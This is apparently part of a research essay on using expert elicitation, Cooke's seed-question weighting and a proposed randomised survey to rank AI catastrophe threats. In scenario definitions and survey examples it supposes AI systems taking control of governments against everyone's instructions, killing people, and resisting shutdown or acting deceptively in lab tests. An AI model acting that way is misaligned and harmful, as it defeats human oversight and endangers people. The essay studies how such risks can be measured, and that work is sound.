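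*Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise*, by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, reports calibration scores from 0.00000001 to 0.52 for 20 experts. The researchers left out the answers of two others who had misunderstood the questions. Eight experts passed a cut-off of 0.01, and two of them received 58% of the weight. The best-scoring cut-off would have kept only those two, but the researchers wanted to include more views. On the seed questions, the weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for an equal-weight average of all 20.

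The choice of experts greatly changed the forecast. For 5 °C of warming, a simplified calculation that treated the melting processes as unrelated gave a median sea-level rise of 81 cm by 2100 when all 20 experts were weighted equally, and 51 cm when only the two best-scoring experts were used. The exact weights hardly mattered among the eight experts who passed the lower cut-off. In the full calculation, equal weights gave a median of 46 cm and performance weights gave 43 cm.

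Nobody will know for a long time whether the experts given no weight were wrong. The cross-validation is not encouraging on this topic, since the earlier ice-sheet study was one of the seven in which equal weights did better. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* also warns that it can be hard to calibrate experts against known data when nobody has observed what they are assessing and its causes are poorly understood. That describes an AI takeover better than a melting ice sheet, because scientists have measured ice sheets losing mass.

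The ice-sheet experts also estimated how likely different processes were to be extreme at the same time, which raised the forecasts by roughly 15%. Cooke's model does not score these judgments. AI experts would have to make many of them, because a race between companies could make both takeover and misuse more likely.

### Seed questions for AI

*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used Cooke's model to study foodborne disease, describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known later. Many questions about AI fit this description. The examples in the table are invented.

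| Kind of seed | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | The best score on a hacking test six months from now | Measures ability, not harm |
| Incident counts | AI-aided frauds recorded in a database next year | Depends on what people report |
| Trials with human users | How much an AI system raises novices' success at a hacking task | Covers one step of an attack |
| Social and economic forecasts | The share of banks that let AI approve loans in two years | Far from a permanent loss of influence |

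A 2026 workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling discussed the first three as sources of evidence, though not as seed questions. Jackson and colleagues report that participants broadly agreed that benchmarks help show whether an ability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it for harm. Incident databases rarely record which AI abilities an attacker used, and the usual lists of software vulnerabilities don't record AI's part at all. An expert could therefore do well on questions about incident counts by knowing how the people who keep the database tend to record incidents.

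Most of these seed questions suit misuse scenarios better than takeover scenarios. Laboratory tests of deception or resistance to shutdown are closer to takeover, but the studies that Uuk and colleagues graded gave little assurance that such results carry over to real use.

Benchmark results also tend to rise together, which breaks the assumption that seeds are independent. In the extreme case, 20 benchmarks depend entirely on the general pace of AI progress, and all 20 true values land in the same interval of an expert's forecasts. If that is one of the two middle intervals, the forecasts were reasonable, but 2N·I is 40 × ln(1/0.45), or 31.9, and the expert's calibration score is below one in a million. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the same rapid progress in language models was behind all four surprises about AI. Seeds from unrelated fields would reduce this problem but would be less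 relevant to AI.

### From next year's benchmarks to the end of human control

Cross-validation shows that skill on some seed questions carries over to others in the same study. It can't test whether that skill carries over to the questions the study was meant to answer, because the answers to those are seldom known in time.

For AI catastrophes, the distance is large. An expert can forecast next year's benchmarks fairly well by extending a trend. Estimating the chance of a takeover means judging what future AI systems will pursue and how governments will respond, and there is no trend to extend for either. Jackson and colleagues report that participants at the 2026 workshop were unsure about a much shorter step, whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI ability would help at one stage of a cyberattack.

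The persuasion tournament offers a little evidence, since participants' accuracy on resolved questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term catastrophe. If the same holds for a panel ranking AI threats, weighting by accuracy would tend to leave the average estimate roughly unchanged but base it on fewer people.

### Quantities and one-off events

Cooke's model needs quantities that someone can eventually measure. Whether AI systems take permanent control by 2100 is a yes-or-no question. An expert can put the probability between 1% and 20%, but no later measurement will show whether the true probability was in that range.

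Analysts could turn each threat into a quantity, such as the number of people it will kill by 2050. This works tolerably well for cyberattacks or fraud, which happen every year, but not for takeover. An expert who gives a deadly takeover a 3% chance must answer 0 for the 5%, 50% and 95% values, because they see a 97% chance that takeover kills no one. An expert who thinks takeover is impossible gives the same three answers.

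Asking experts for a 99.9% value would reveal the difference, but the seed questions could not test their answers. If the experts are well calibrated, an analyst with 20 seed questions should expect only 0.02 true values above the experts' 99.9% values, and would need about 1,000 questions to expect one. Yes-or-no seed questions about rare events have the same problem, because a few dozen will seldom show which of two low estimates was right.

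The remaining option is to weight experts by how well they estimate ordinary quantities and apply those weights to their probabilities of catastrophe. Colson and Cooke's evidence does not cover that use.

Rankings face a further difficulty. In his reply to Clemen, Cooke shows that scoring rules for individual forecasts can reward probabilities that are wildly inaccurate as a set. He imagines two weather forecasters who each give 1,000 probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%. When the first says 5%, it rains 5% of the time, and so on up the scale. When the second gives a figure below 50%, it never rains, and when the figure is above 50%, it always does. Yet a common scoring rule rates the second forecaster higher, by 0.835 to 0.665.

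But anyone who wants a ranking should prefer the second forecaster too, because that forecaster puts every rainy day above every dry one, while the first makes many mistakes in the order. An AI expert could likewise state poor probabilities and still rank the threats correctly. Weights based on calibration would give that expert very little influence.

### Biases that the seeds do not trigger

Cooke's model handles overconfidence better than other biases, because experts whose ranges are much too narrow lose nearly all their weight. It can also penalise experts who consistently err in one direction. Experts who underestimate the answer to every seed question because they expect things to stay as they are would score badly, so well-chosen seed questions might reveal some cases of normalcy bias.

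A seed question about a benchmark score contains no story, frightening image or list of threats that divides the possibilities unevenly. If films have doubled one expert's estimate of the probability of AI takeover, but that expert answers the seed questions exactly as a colleague does, Cooke's model gives both experts the same weight.

An analyst could choose seeds that provoke some of these biases, but the standard score might still not reveal them. For example, an expert might answer ten questions about dramatic causes of death, such as plane crashes, and ten about dull ones, such as falls. If the expert overestimates the dramatic causes, with counts of 2, 7, 1 and 0, and underestimates the dull ones, with counts of 0, 1, 7 and 2, each set alone has a calibration score of about 0.03. Together, the counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, and the score is a respectable 0.62 because the two errors cancel.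 In a ranking, though, both errors would push dramatic threats above dull ones. An analyst who suspected this bias would have to score the two sets separately.

Cooke's weights, like a simple average, cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares. The model only weights the experts' judgments, and a weighted average never lies outside the range of the individual answers. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers tend to assume that the model adjusts the judgments, as a technician adjusts an instrument.

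The choice of seeds can even bias the ranking. In a hypothetical panel, half the members are engineers who put takeover at 12%, and half are social scientists who put it at 4%. Everyone puts misuse at 8%. With equal weights, takeover also gets 8%, and the two threats tie. Seeds about benchmarks and seeds about labour markets would both be defensible. If the seeds are all about benchmarks and the engineers earn 90% of the weight, takeover rises to 11.2% and ranks first. If the seeds are about labour markets and the social scientists earn 90%, takeover falls to 4.8% and ranks second.

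Cooke's model could help identify people who know the limits of their knowledge about measurable developments in AI, but there is no good evidence yet that it can identify those who rank catastrophes correctly.

### What AI risk modellers have done so far

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempts to quantify AI threats using expert estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a threat into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. Experts estimate how these figures change as AI systems score higher on chosen benchmarks. They follow the IDEA protocol, the form of Delphi with open discussion, and give a most likely value and a range for each figure.

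In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one kind of attack, and language models acting as experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. In the risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm from seven of the nine kinds of attack. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

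The human experts differed widely in how confident they were about their own uncertainty. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Disagreement about quantities can strongly affect an average. If eight experts expect 100 attacks a year and a ninth expects 10,000, the mean is 1,200, and the ninth expert accounts for more than 90% of it.

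Seed questions, which have known answers, would give some indication of whether to trust the ninth expert. SaferAI's methodology cites earlier work by Cooke on structured elicitation, but none of its six steps involves scoring experts on such questions, and its summaries of the procedure do not mention performance weights. The 2026 workshop considered specialists, superforecasters and simulated experts as sources of estimates. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss Cooke's weights either.

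Besides doubting the choice of weights, workshop participants thought that meaningful estimates require knowledge of both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and few experts have both. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. They think expert judgment is increasingly used partly to make up for tests of AI systems that don't capture real-world risk.

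Since there are no past AI catastrophes to test a whole risk model against, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of it. A trial that measures how much AI helps novice hackers can test the estimate for one step of an attack. The same trial could supply a seed question if the experts made their forecasts before the results came out. Such trials already exist in cybersecurity, so SaferAI or another group could add seed questions to an expert study in that field and compare the weighted results with the unweighted ones.

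They also argue that agreement on order can matter more for decisions than agreement on numbers. Two risk models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same three safety measures in the same order. Analysts could check a panel's ranking of threats in a similar way, by computing it with equal weights, with performance weights and with more than one set of seed questions. If the order stayed the same each time, it would not depend on which experts did best on a particular set of seed questions, though a bias shared by every expert could still have produced it.

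## How should a survey of threat models be designed?

Averaging experts' answers or weighting experts by performance can't remove a bias that every expert shares. A survey therefore has to prevent such biases through its questions or, where it can't, measure them. The survey proposed here, which nobody has run, would ask experts which AI catastrophe is most likely and give random groups different versions of the questions to see whether the ranking changes.

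### What counts as a catastrophe

The survey first needs a definition that applies equally to every threat, such as this one:

> An AI catastrophe is a series of events that begins before 2051, would not have happened without AI, and either kills at least 800 million people within five years or, for at least ten years, leaves 90% of the world's people with no practical way to change who or what governs them.

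The words "would not have happened without AI" exclude a nuclear war that AI did not cause but that a well-designed AI would have prevented. The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues technically included such a war. "Ten years" replaces "permanently" because nobody could check whether a loss of power was permanent, but this change means that a world dictatorship that falls after eleven years also counts.

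The definition still puts mass death and loss of political power in one category, so it supports a ranking only by probability. A ranking by expected harm requires a separate question about how bad each outcome would be.

Experts also need to know what to assume about policy. In the 2025 panel, Saeri and colleagues described safety measures only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor experts on a number with no clear practical meaning. A specific legal condition is clearer than their phrase and doesn't require such a figure. For example, the survey could ask for one estimate that allows for whatever laws the expert expects, and another that assumes no government gains the power to block the release of an AI system before 2051.

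The survey's two main questions then ask experts to estimate the probability of at least one AI catastrophe and, assuming one happens, to divide 100 points among the kinds that could come first. Multiplying each expert's two answers gives an overall probability for each threat. The researchers should publish the panel's rankings by points and by overall probability, since the two can differ.

### A rule for overlaps

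Asking which catastrophe comes first keeps a world with two catastrophes from counting twice. It does not settle what to do with one catastrophe that fits two descriptions. For that, experts can go through a fixed list of questions and stop at the first "yes":

1. Did AI systems take power or kill people against the instructions of everyone responsible for them? Count it as takeover.
2. Did states cause it by fighting each other? Count it as war.
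3. Did a person or group use AI to take or keep power? Count it as dictatorship.
4. Did a person or group use AI to kill on purpose? Count it as an attack.
5. Did people lose their influence although nobody set out to take it from them? Count it as gradual loss.

Anything left goes to "other".

This rule assigns every borderline case to the earlier option. If terrorists order an AI system to design a virus and it releases a much deadlier one than they wanted, the disaster counts as takeover. A different order of questions would be just as defensible, so the survey should ask experts how much their answers depend on the order. An expert might give takeover 35 points and attack 25, and say that 12 of the 35 are for cases where terrorists lose control of their AI. With the questions reversed, takeover would get 23 points and attack 37. If many experts answer like this, the researchers should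 report that the ranking depends on a definition.

Each of the five named options needs a short description. All five descriptions should have about the same length, the same number of steps and equally concrete language, so that a good plot or a frightening image doesn't favour one option. People who don't take part in the survey can rate the drafts for vividness and coherence, and the researchers can rewrite any that stand out.

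Specialists should check the drafts too. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) had eight people with training or publications in responsible AI validate its survey scenarios. They took a median of 45 minutes and each received a $50 gift card. That is cheap, but all eight were under 35 and seven were students, so they could easily have shared blind spots. Saeri and colleagues tested their severity scale by having six experts think aloud as they used it, which can reveal misreadings that a written comment would not. For each threat model, at least one reviewer should take the threat seriously, because a sceptic may not notice when the description omits the step that makes it plausible.

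### One event, three descriptions

To measure the effect of detail and vividness, the survey can include a separate question about takeover and randomly assign each respondent one version of the scenario. Every respondent then answers "How likely is this?"

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare | Before 2051, AI systems take control of most of the world's governments, against the instructions of everyone responsible for those systems, and keep it for at least ten years. |
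| Detailed | Before 2051, two companies race to release a more capable AI, and one skips its safety tests. As a result, AI systems take control of most of the world's governments, against the instructions of everyone responsible for those systems, and keep it for at least ten years. |
| Vivid | The bare text, followed by: "A president shouts orders down the phone, but the soldiers, the banks and the power stations answer only to machines. This scene is an illustration. Count any event that fits the first sentence, whether or not it looks like this." |

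The detailed version describes a narrower event, because a takeover could also happen without such a race. Under the conjunction rule, its probability cannot be higher than the bare version's and should normally be lower.

The vivid version describes the same event as the bare one because its last sentence keeps the scene from adding a condition. Without that sentence, a careful expert could reasonably give the vivid version a lower probability, since a takeover might not involve a shouting president. With it, a coherent panel should give both versions the same probability, apart from chance differences between the groups.

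Even if experts give the detailed version a lower probability than the bare one, the detail may still have inflated their estimate. For a stricter test, researchers can also ask the group that saw the bare version how likely it is that a takeover, if one happens, would result from such a race. Suppose this group puts takeover at 8% and the chance that a race would be the cause at 25%, which implies 2% for the detailed version. If the other group gives that version 6%, its answer is consistent with the conjunction rule but three times what the first group's answers imply.

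The vivid version is also longer than the bare one and contains an example, and either difference could change the answers. A fourth version could replace the scene with a dull sentence of the same length, such as "Officials' orders might no longer have any effect on the armed forces, the banking system or the electricity supply." A difference in answers between the vivid and dull versions would be much better evidence that vividness itself has an effect.

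### Order, grouping and number format

The remaining choices should also vary at random, independently of each other. A computer can shuffle the order of the threats and put "other" at the top of the list for half the experts and at the bottom for the rest, because people may give the last option whatever points they have left.

Half the panel should see war, dictatorship and attack as separate options, and the other half should see them combined as "people use AI to fight, rule or kill". Comparing the two groups' answers measures the tendency to spread probability evenly across the listed options, which *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes.

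Grouping related questions on one screen can make them easier to answer, but it can also affect the answers. The designers of a medical model of oesophageal cancer needed several thousand conditional probabilities from doctors. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) explains that they grouped related questions so that the doctors would not have to keep switching between sets of assumptions. But Prava and colleagues found that the order of questions, and whether they share a screen, can change how strongly earlier answers influence later ones. A reasonable compromise is to put all the steps of one threat on a single screen and start each threat on a new one. Shuffling the threats then keeps the remaining influence from always favouring the same one.

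For the overall probability of catastrophe, half the experts should answer in percentages, with decimals allowed, and half as "1 in X". Both halves should see the same examples of rare events, so that only the format differs. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number. To catch this mistake, the survey can show experts their answer in both formats after they give it and let them change it. The researchers would use the original answers to test the effect of format and the revised ones for the results.

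### Private estimates, steps and seed questions

Experts should answer every question privately, before they see anyone else's answers. If the researchers then run a Delphi exchange, they can collect a second set of answers afterwards and publish both sets, because experts who have read the same arguments no longer give independent estimates.

Each expert should also estimate some of the threats step by step. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps covers only one route to the catastrophe, so the expert adds a figure for all other routes. For example, four steps might multiply to 3%, and other routes might add 2%, for a total of 5%. If the same expert put the threat at 10% overall, at least one of the two totals is wrong. The survey should record both totals before pointing out the gap, then ask which one the expert would change and why. Half the experts should do the steps first, because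 whichever estimate comes first may anchor the other.

Every threat needs to be broken into steps, because if only some are, those could fall in the ranking for that reason alone. But each expert can break down just a few of them. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked each researcher about only four of 39 tasks and still got around 250 estimates per task. If 282 experts each broke down two of the five named threats, chosen at random, every threat would get about 113 stepwise estimates.

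Seed questions are useful only if they resolve quickly. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 questions three years after the tournament. Survey designers should prefer questions that resolve within a year and take them from several fields, so that one surprise about AI progress does not determine every expert's score.

The survey could also ask experts to predict the panel's median, and the researchers could score those predictions immediately. They must keep this question separate from the one about the expert's own belief, to avoid the confusion that arose over the LEAP survey.

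### How many experts does it take?

The sample has to be large enough to tell an effect of wording from chance. For small probabilities it helps to work in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a change from 1% to 2% then counts for about as much as one from 5% to 10%. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.5 in log-odds between two versions, which is enough to turn 5% into 8%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. If experts' answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, each version needs

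n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.5² = 141

people. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Two versions need 282 experts, and the three in the table need 423.

Here is what past surveys could have detected if they had divided their respondents between two versions:

| Respondents | Per version | Smallest detectable difference (log-odds) | What 5% would have to become |
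|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (all respondents in 2020) | 37 or 38 | 0.97 | 12% |
| 272 (all experts in 2025) | 136 | 0.51 | 8% |
| 163 (the most-rated risk in 2025) | 81 or 82 | 0.66 | 9% |
| 34 (the least-rated risk in 2025) | 17 | 1.44 | 18% |

The 2025 panel was almost exactly the size needed for one comparison between two versions, provided everyone answered. The 2020 survey could have reliably detected an effect only if it more than doubled a 5% estimate.

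Even 141 people per version may be too few. In the 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. If that half ran from 1% to 20% and the log-odds were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 2.4, and each version would need more than 350 people. Testing all five threats for an effect of vividness also requires more people, because five tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if they are independent. Using a 1% level for each test reduces that chance to about 5% but increases the 141 to 210.

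Some experts will answer 0%, which has no log-odds, so the researchers have to decide in advance how to treat these answers. Replacing 0% with one in a thousand gives a log-odds of about −7, and replacing it with one in a million gives about −14, so a few such answers could decide the result. A test that uses only the order of the answers avoids the problem.

A within-person design, in which each expert answers both versions, needs far fewer people because it removes the differences between optimists and pessimists. If experts' two answers have a correlation of 0.8, 29 people are enough instead of 282. But experts who see both versions can notice that one contains the other, or that they describe the same event, and make their answers consistent. The design would then mostly test whether experts can spot an inconsistency, rather than how a description affects people who see only that one.

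As a compromise, each expert can read some threats in the vivid version and others in the bare one, but never the same threat twice. For each threat, the researchers can then subtract the expert's average answer on the other four, which removes much of that person's general pessimism. If answers about different threats have a correlation of 0.6, this halves the required sample to about 71 people per version. The method would underestimate the effect of vividness if a frightening description of one threat made the expert more worried about all of them.

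### Ranking, comparing or dividing points

Experts could rank the options by dividing 100 points among them, ordering them directly, or comparing them two at a time. They could also use best-worst choice, in which they see a few options at a time and pick the most and the least likely.

| Format | Task with six options | What the answers don't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Put all six in order | The size of the gaps |
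| Paired comparison | Pick the likelier of two, 15 times | How much likelier it is |
| Best-worst choice | Pick the likeliest and the least likely in several sets of four | The size of the gaps, and the order of the middle two in each set |
| Probability allocation | Divide 100 points | How far the number of options influenced the points |

Best-worst choice, in which people pick the top and bottom options from each small set, is the most practical format for a long list. Ranking six options is quick, but ranking 24 is tedious because people have to keep track of the middle of the list. Comparing every pair of 24 options would take 276 questions. Best-worst choice could show each option three times using 18 sets of four, and each response would give the order of five of the six pairs in its set.

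Paired comparisons can reveal when an expert's answers are inconsistent. If an expert says takeover is more likely than war, war is more likely than an attack, and an attack is more likely than takeover, no set of probabilities fits those answers. A panel's majority votes can form the same cycle even when every expert is consistent. For example, if three experts rank the threats as takeover, war, attack; war, attack, takeover; and attack, takeover, war, then two of the three put takeover above war, two put war above attack, and two put attack above takeover.

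Paired comparisons can also make a small difference look large when experts agree. If every expert thinks takeover is 10.1% likely and an attack 10%, takeover wins every comparison, although the difference is far too small to matter to a funder. Only the allocation of points shows how small the difference is, and only points can be multiplied by an overall probability or by the severity of each outcome. With six options, the survey should therefore use points. To check the order, it can add a few paired comparisons between threats to which the expert gave nearly equal points.

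### Correcting for equal shares

A disadvantage of points is that experts' answers drift towards an equal share for each option. Half the panel saw three of the options merged into one, so the researchers can estimate this pull and subtract it. They can use the linear model from *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, in which each answer is *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*p*, where *w* is the strength of the pull, *n* is the number of options and *p* is the share the expert would give without the pull.

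The merged option is one of four, so the pull toward an even split contributes *w*/4 to its share of the points. When its three parts are listed separately, they are three of six options, and the pull contributes *w*/2 to their total. Two random halves of a panel should have the same beliefs on average, so the difference between the totals is *w*/4. If the merged option gets 40% and the three parts get 47.5%, *w* is 0.3 and the panel's average belief is (40% − 7.5%)/0.7, or about 46%.

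This correction changes the gaps between threats, the totals for groups of threats, and any ranking by expected harm. It can also correct a comparison between a threat that the list splits and one that it doesn't. If *w* is the same for everyone, the correction cannot change the order of options on a single list, because it subtracts the same amount from each answer and divides by the same number.

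The correction assumes that a pull towards equal shares explains the whole difference between the two halves. But seeing "dictatorship" as a separate option may have reminded some experts of a danger they had forgotten. If so, the correction would remove a real improvement in their answers. Prava and colleagues extend the linear model to include anchoring on two earlier answers, but researchers still can't use such a model to determine whether a reminder made an expert more accurate.

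*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* recovers beliefs in another way, from separate yes-or-no questions about each option. It assumes that the odds people report are the odds they believe raised to a power λ. If λ is 1, they report what they believe, and if it is below 1, their answers move towards 50%. For example, if λ is 0.7, an expert who believes that four mutually exclusive threats have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% reports about 43%, 36%, 27% and 18%, which add up to 124%. The analyst recovers the original figures by finding the λ that makes the beliefs total 100%. Scaling the answers down to 100% would instead give 35%, 29%, 22% and 14%, which puts the most likely threat too close to the others.

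The paper tests the method on data from 308 students who estimated the chance of each number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The recovered beliefs were close to the true probabilities but still too high for five heads and for the most extreme results, so correcting for equal shares does not remove other errors.

More worryingly, the pull varied. When λ was fitted separately to different groupings of the same coin tosses, it ranged from 0.05 (an almost equal split) to 2.17 (exaggerated differences between options). For one list of five options, correcting with a single λ fit worse than assuming no distortion. A survey should therefore estimate the pull from its own lists rather than borrow a figure from another study, and publish the uncorrected results beside the corrected ones.

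*Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes a more general approach, in which analysts train a statistical model on experts' past estimates and the true values, then use it to correct new estimates. This could adjust forecasts of next year's cyberattacks, but there are no true values to train on for catastrophes.

### How to report incoherence

The researchers should write down their tests and rules before they collect any answers, so that they can't choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They should then publish the private answers, the difference between each pair of versions with its margin of error, and the gap between each expert's overall and stepwise estimates. They should not remove experts who gave inconsistent estimates after seeing the results, because those who broke down a threat carefully had more chances to contradict themselves than those who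 left the question blank.

Counting the experts who break a rule of probability can be misleading, since some will do so by accident. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that random noise in judgment can explain many apparent biases. In the simplest form of its model, noise of size *d* turns a probability *P* into an average answer of (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*. With *d* at 0.1, a belief of 5% produces an average answer of 14%.

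*Surprisingly Rational* uses four probabilities in its test: those of A, B, both together, and at least one of them. The first two should add up to the same total as the last two. Suppose an expert believes that a takeover has a 10% chance, an attack 20%, both 5%, and at least one 25%. Noise turns these into 18%, 26%, 14% and 30%. All four are wrong, but each pair adds up to 44%, because the noise raises both totals by the same amount. The paper found that the two totals matched almost exactly in people's answers.

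An AI survey could include the four questions, but cancellation would not show that noise was the cause. A pull towards equal shares with *w* at 0.2 would produce the same four figures, because the equal share for a yes-or-no question is 50%. To measure noise directly, the researchers would have to ask some experts the same question again a few weeks later.

Group averages are more robust to noise than counts of individual errors. Noise that affects the bare and detailed versions of a scenario equally can bring their averages closer together, but it can't raise the detailed version's average above the bare version's. If the detailed version's average is clearly higher when two large random groups are compared, the difference needs another explanation.

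### When to publish tiers

A numbered list of threats implies a difference between first and second place that the data may not support. Researchers can check by drawing thousands of new panels at random from the experts who answered, with repeats allowed, and ranking the threats again each time. A sensible rule is to place one threat above another only if it ranks higher in at least 95% of these panels and under every version of the questions, and otherwise to put both in the same tier.

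In a hypothetical survey, takeover averages 24 points with bare descriptions and 29 with vivid ones, an attack averages 26 and 25, and gradual loss averages 12 and 11. Takeover and attack belong in the same tier because their order depends on the description. Gradual loss belongs in a lower tier because it scores lowest with both kinds of description.

Threats can be hard to sort into tiers when the survey doesn't clearly separate those next to each other in the ranking. The responses might not show whether an attack is likelier than war, or war likelier than dictatorship, but still show clearly that an attack is likelier than dictatorship. It is then more honest to publish a range of ranks for each threat, such as "first or second" for an attack and "first to third" for war.

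Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend estimating likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the history needed for precise figures doesn't exist. Bands suit the paper's purpose of assessing the absolute risk from an AI system, but they work less well for ranking threats. Order-of-magnitude bands would put the medians for all five named scenarios in 2020 together, between 10% and 100%, but would separate threats at 9% and 11%. Tiers based on the gaps between threats avoid this problem.

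### Is such a survey practical?

An expert taking the survey would enter roughly 80 figures, 60 of them for the 20 seed questions, which need three numbers each and have nothing directly to do with catastrophe. That is not extreme for the field. In the 2025 panel, the scales for a single risk had 38 entries, including ratings for seven kinds of actor and 14 industries. But *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* lists fatigue among the causes of poor estimates, and tired experts may be more likely to spread their points evenly. The seed questions could go in a separate, paid session. If something has to be cut, it should probably be the seed questions, because nobody knows whether skill on them carries over to catastrophes.

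Finding enough specialists is harder. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through the channels they could track, and 163 of them, or 20%, completed the survey. At that rate, 282 responses would take about 1,400 invitations, and there may not be 1,400 people who know these threats well. A survey could instead test its wording on AI researchers in general and reserve the specialists for the ranking. The 1,345 researchers who answered the question about concern in 2023 would have been enough to test nine versions of the wording. If vivid wording strongly affected their answers, that would suggest the specialists' ranking may be biased too, though specialists who have thought about a threat for years may react less to a new description of it.

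Matched descriptions can obscure real differences between threats, which vary in how many things have to go wrong and in how clearly anyone can describe them. If gradual loss of influence is vague because nobody has worked out how it would become irreversible, a polished description hides a good reason to doubt it. If an attack needs only two steps, describing it in four makes it seem harder than it is. The researchers should therefore match the style of the descriptions without changing the conditions each event requires, even if that leaves one threat with fewer steps.

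Survey designers can also show a random part of the panel each threat as its proponents would describe it, with the proponents choosing the length and detail. If gradual loss ranks fourth in its proponents' words but second in the version matched for length and detail, the proponents' writing may be dull, or the matching may have concealed a weakness. The experts' written reasons would help to decide between these explanations, particularly if those who saw the proponents' version name a missing step that the matched version glossed over.
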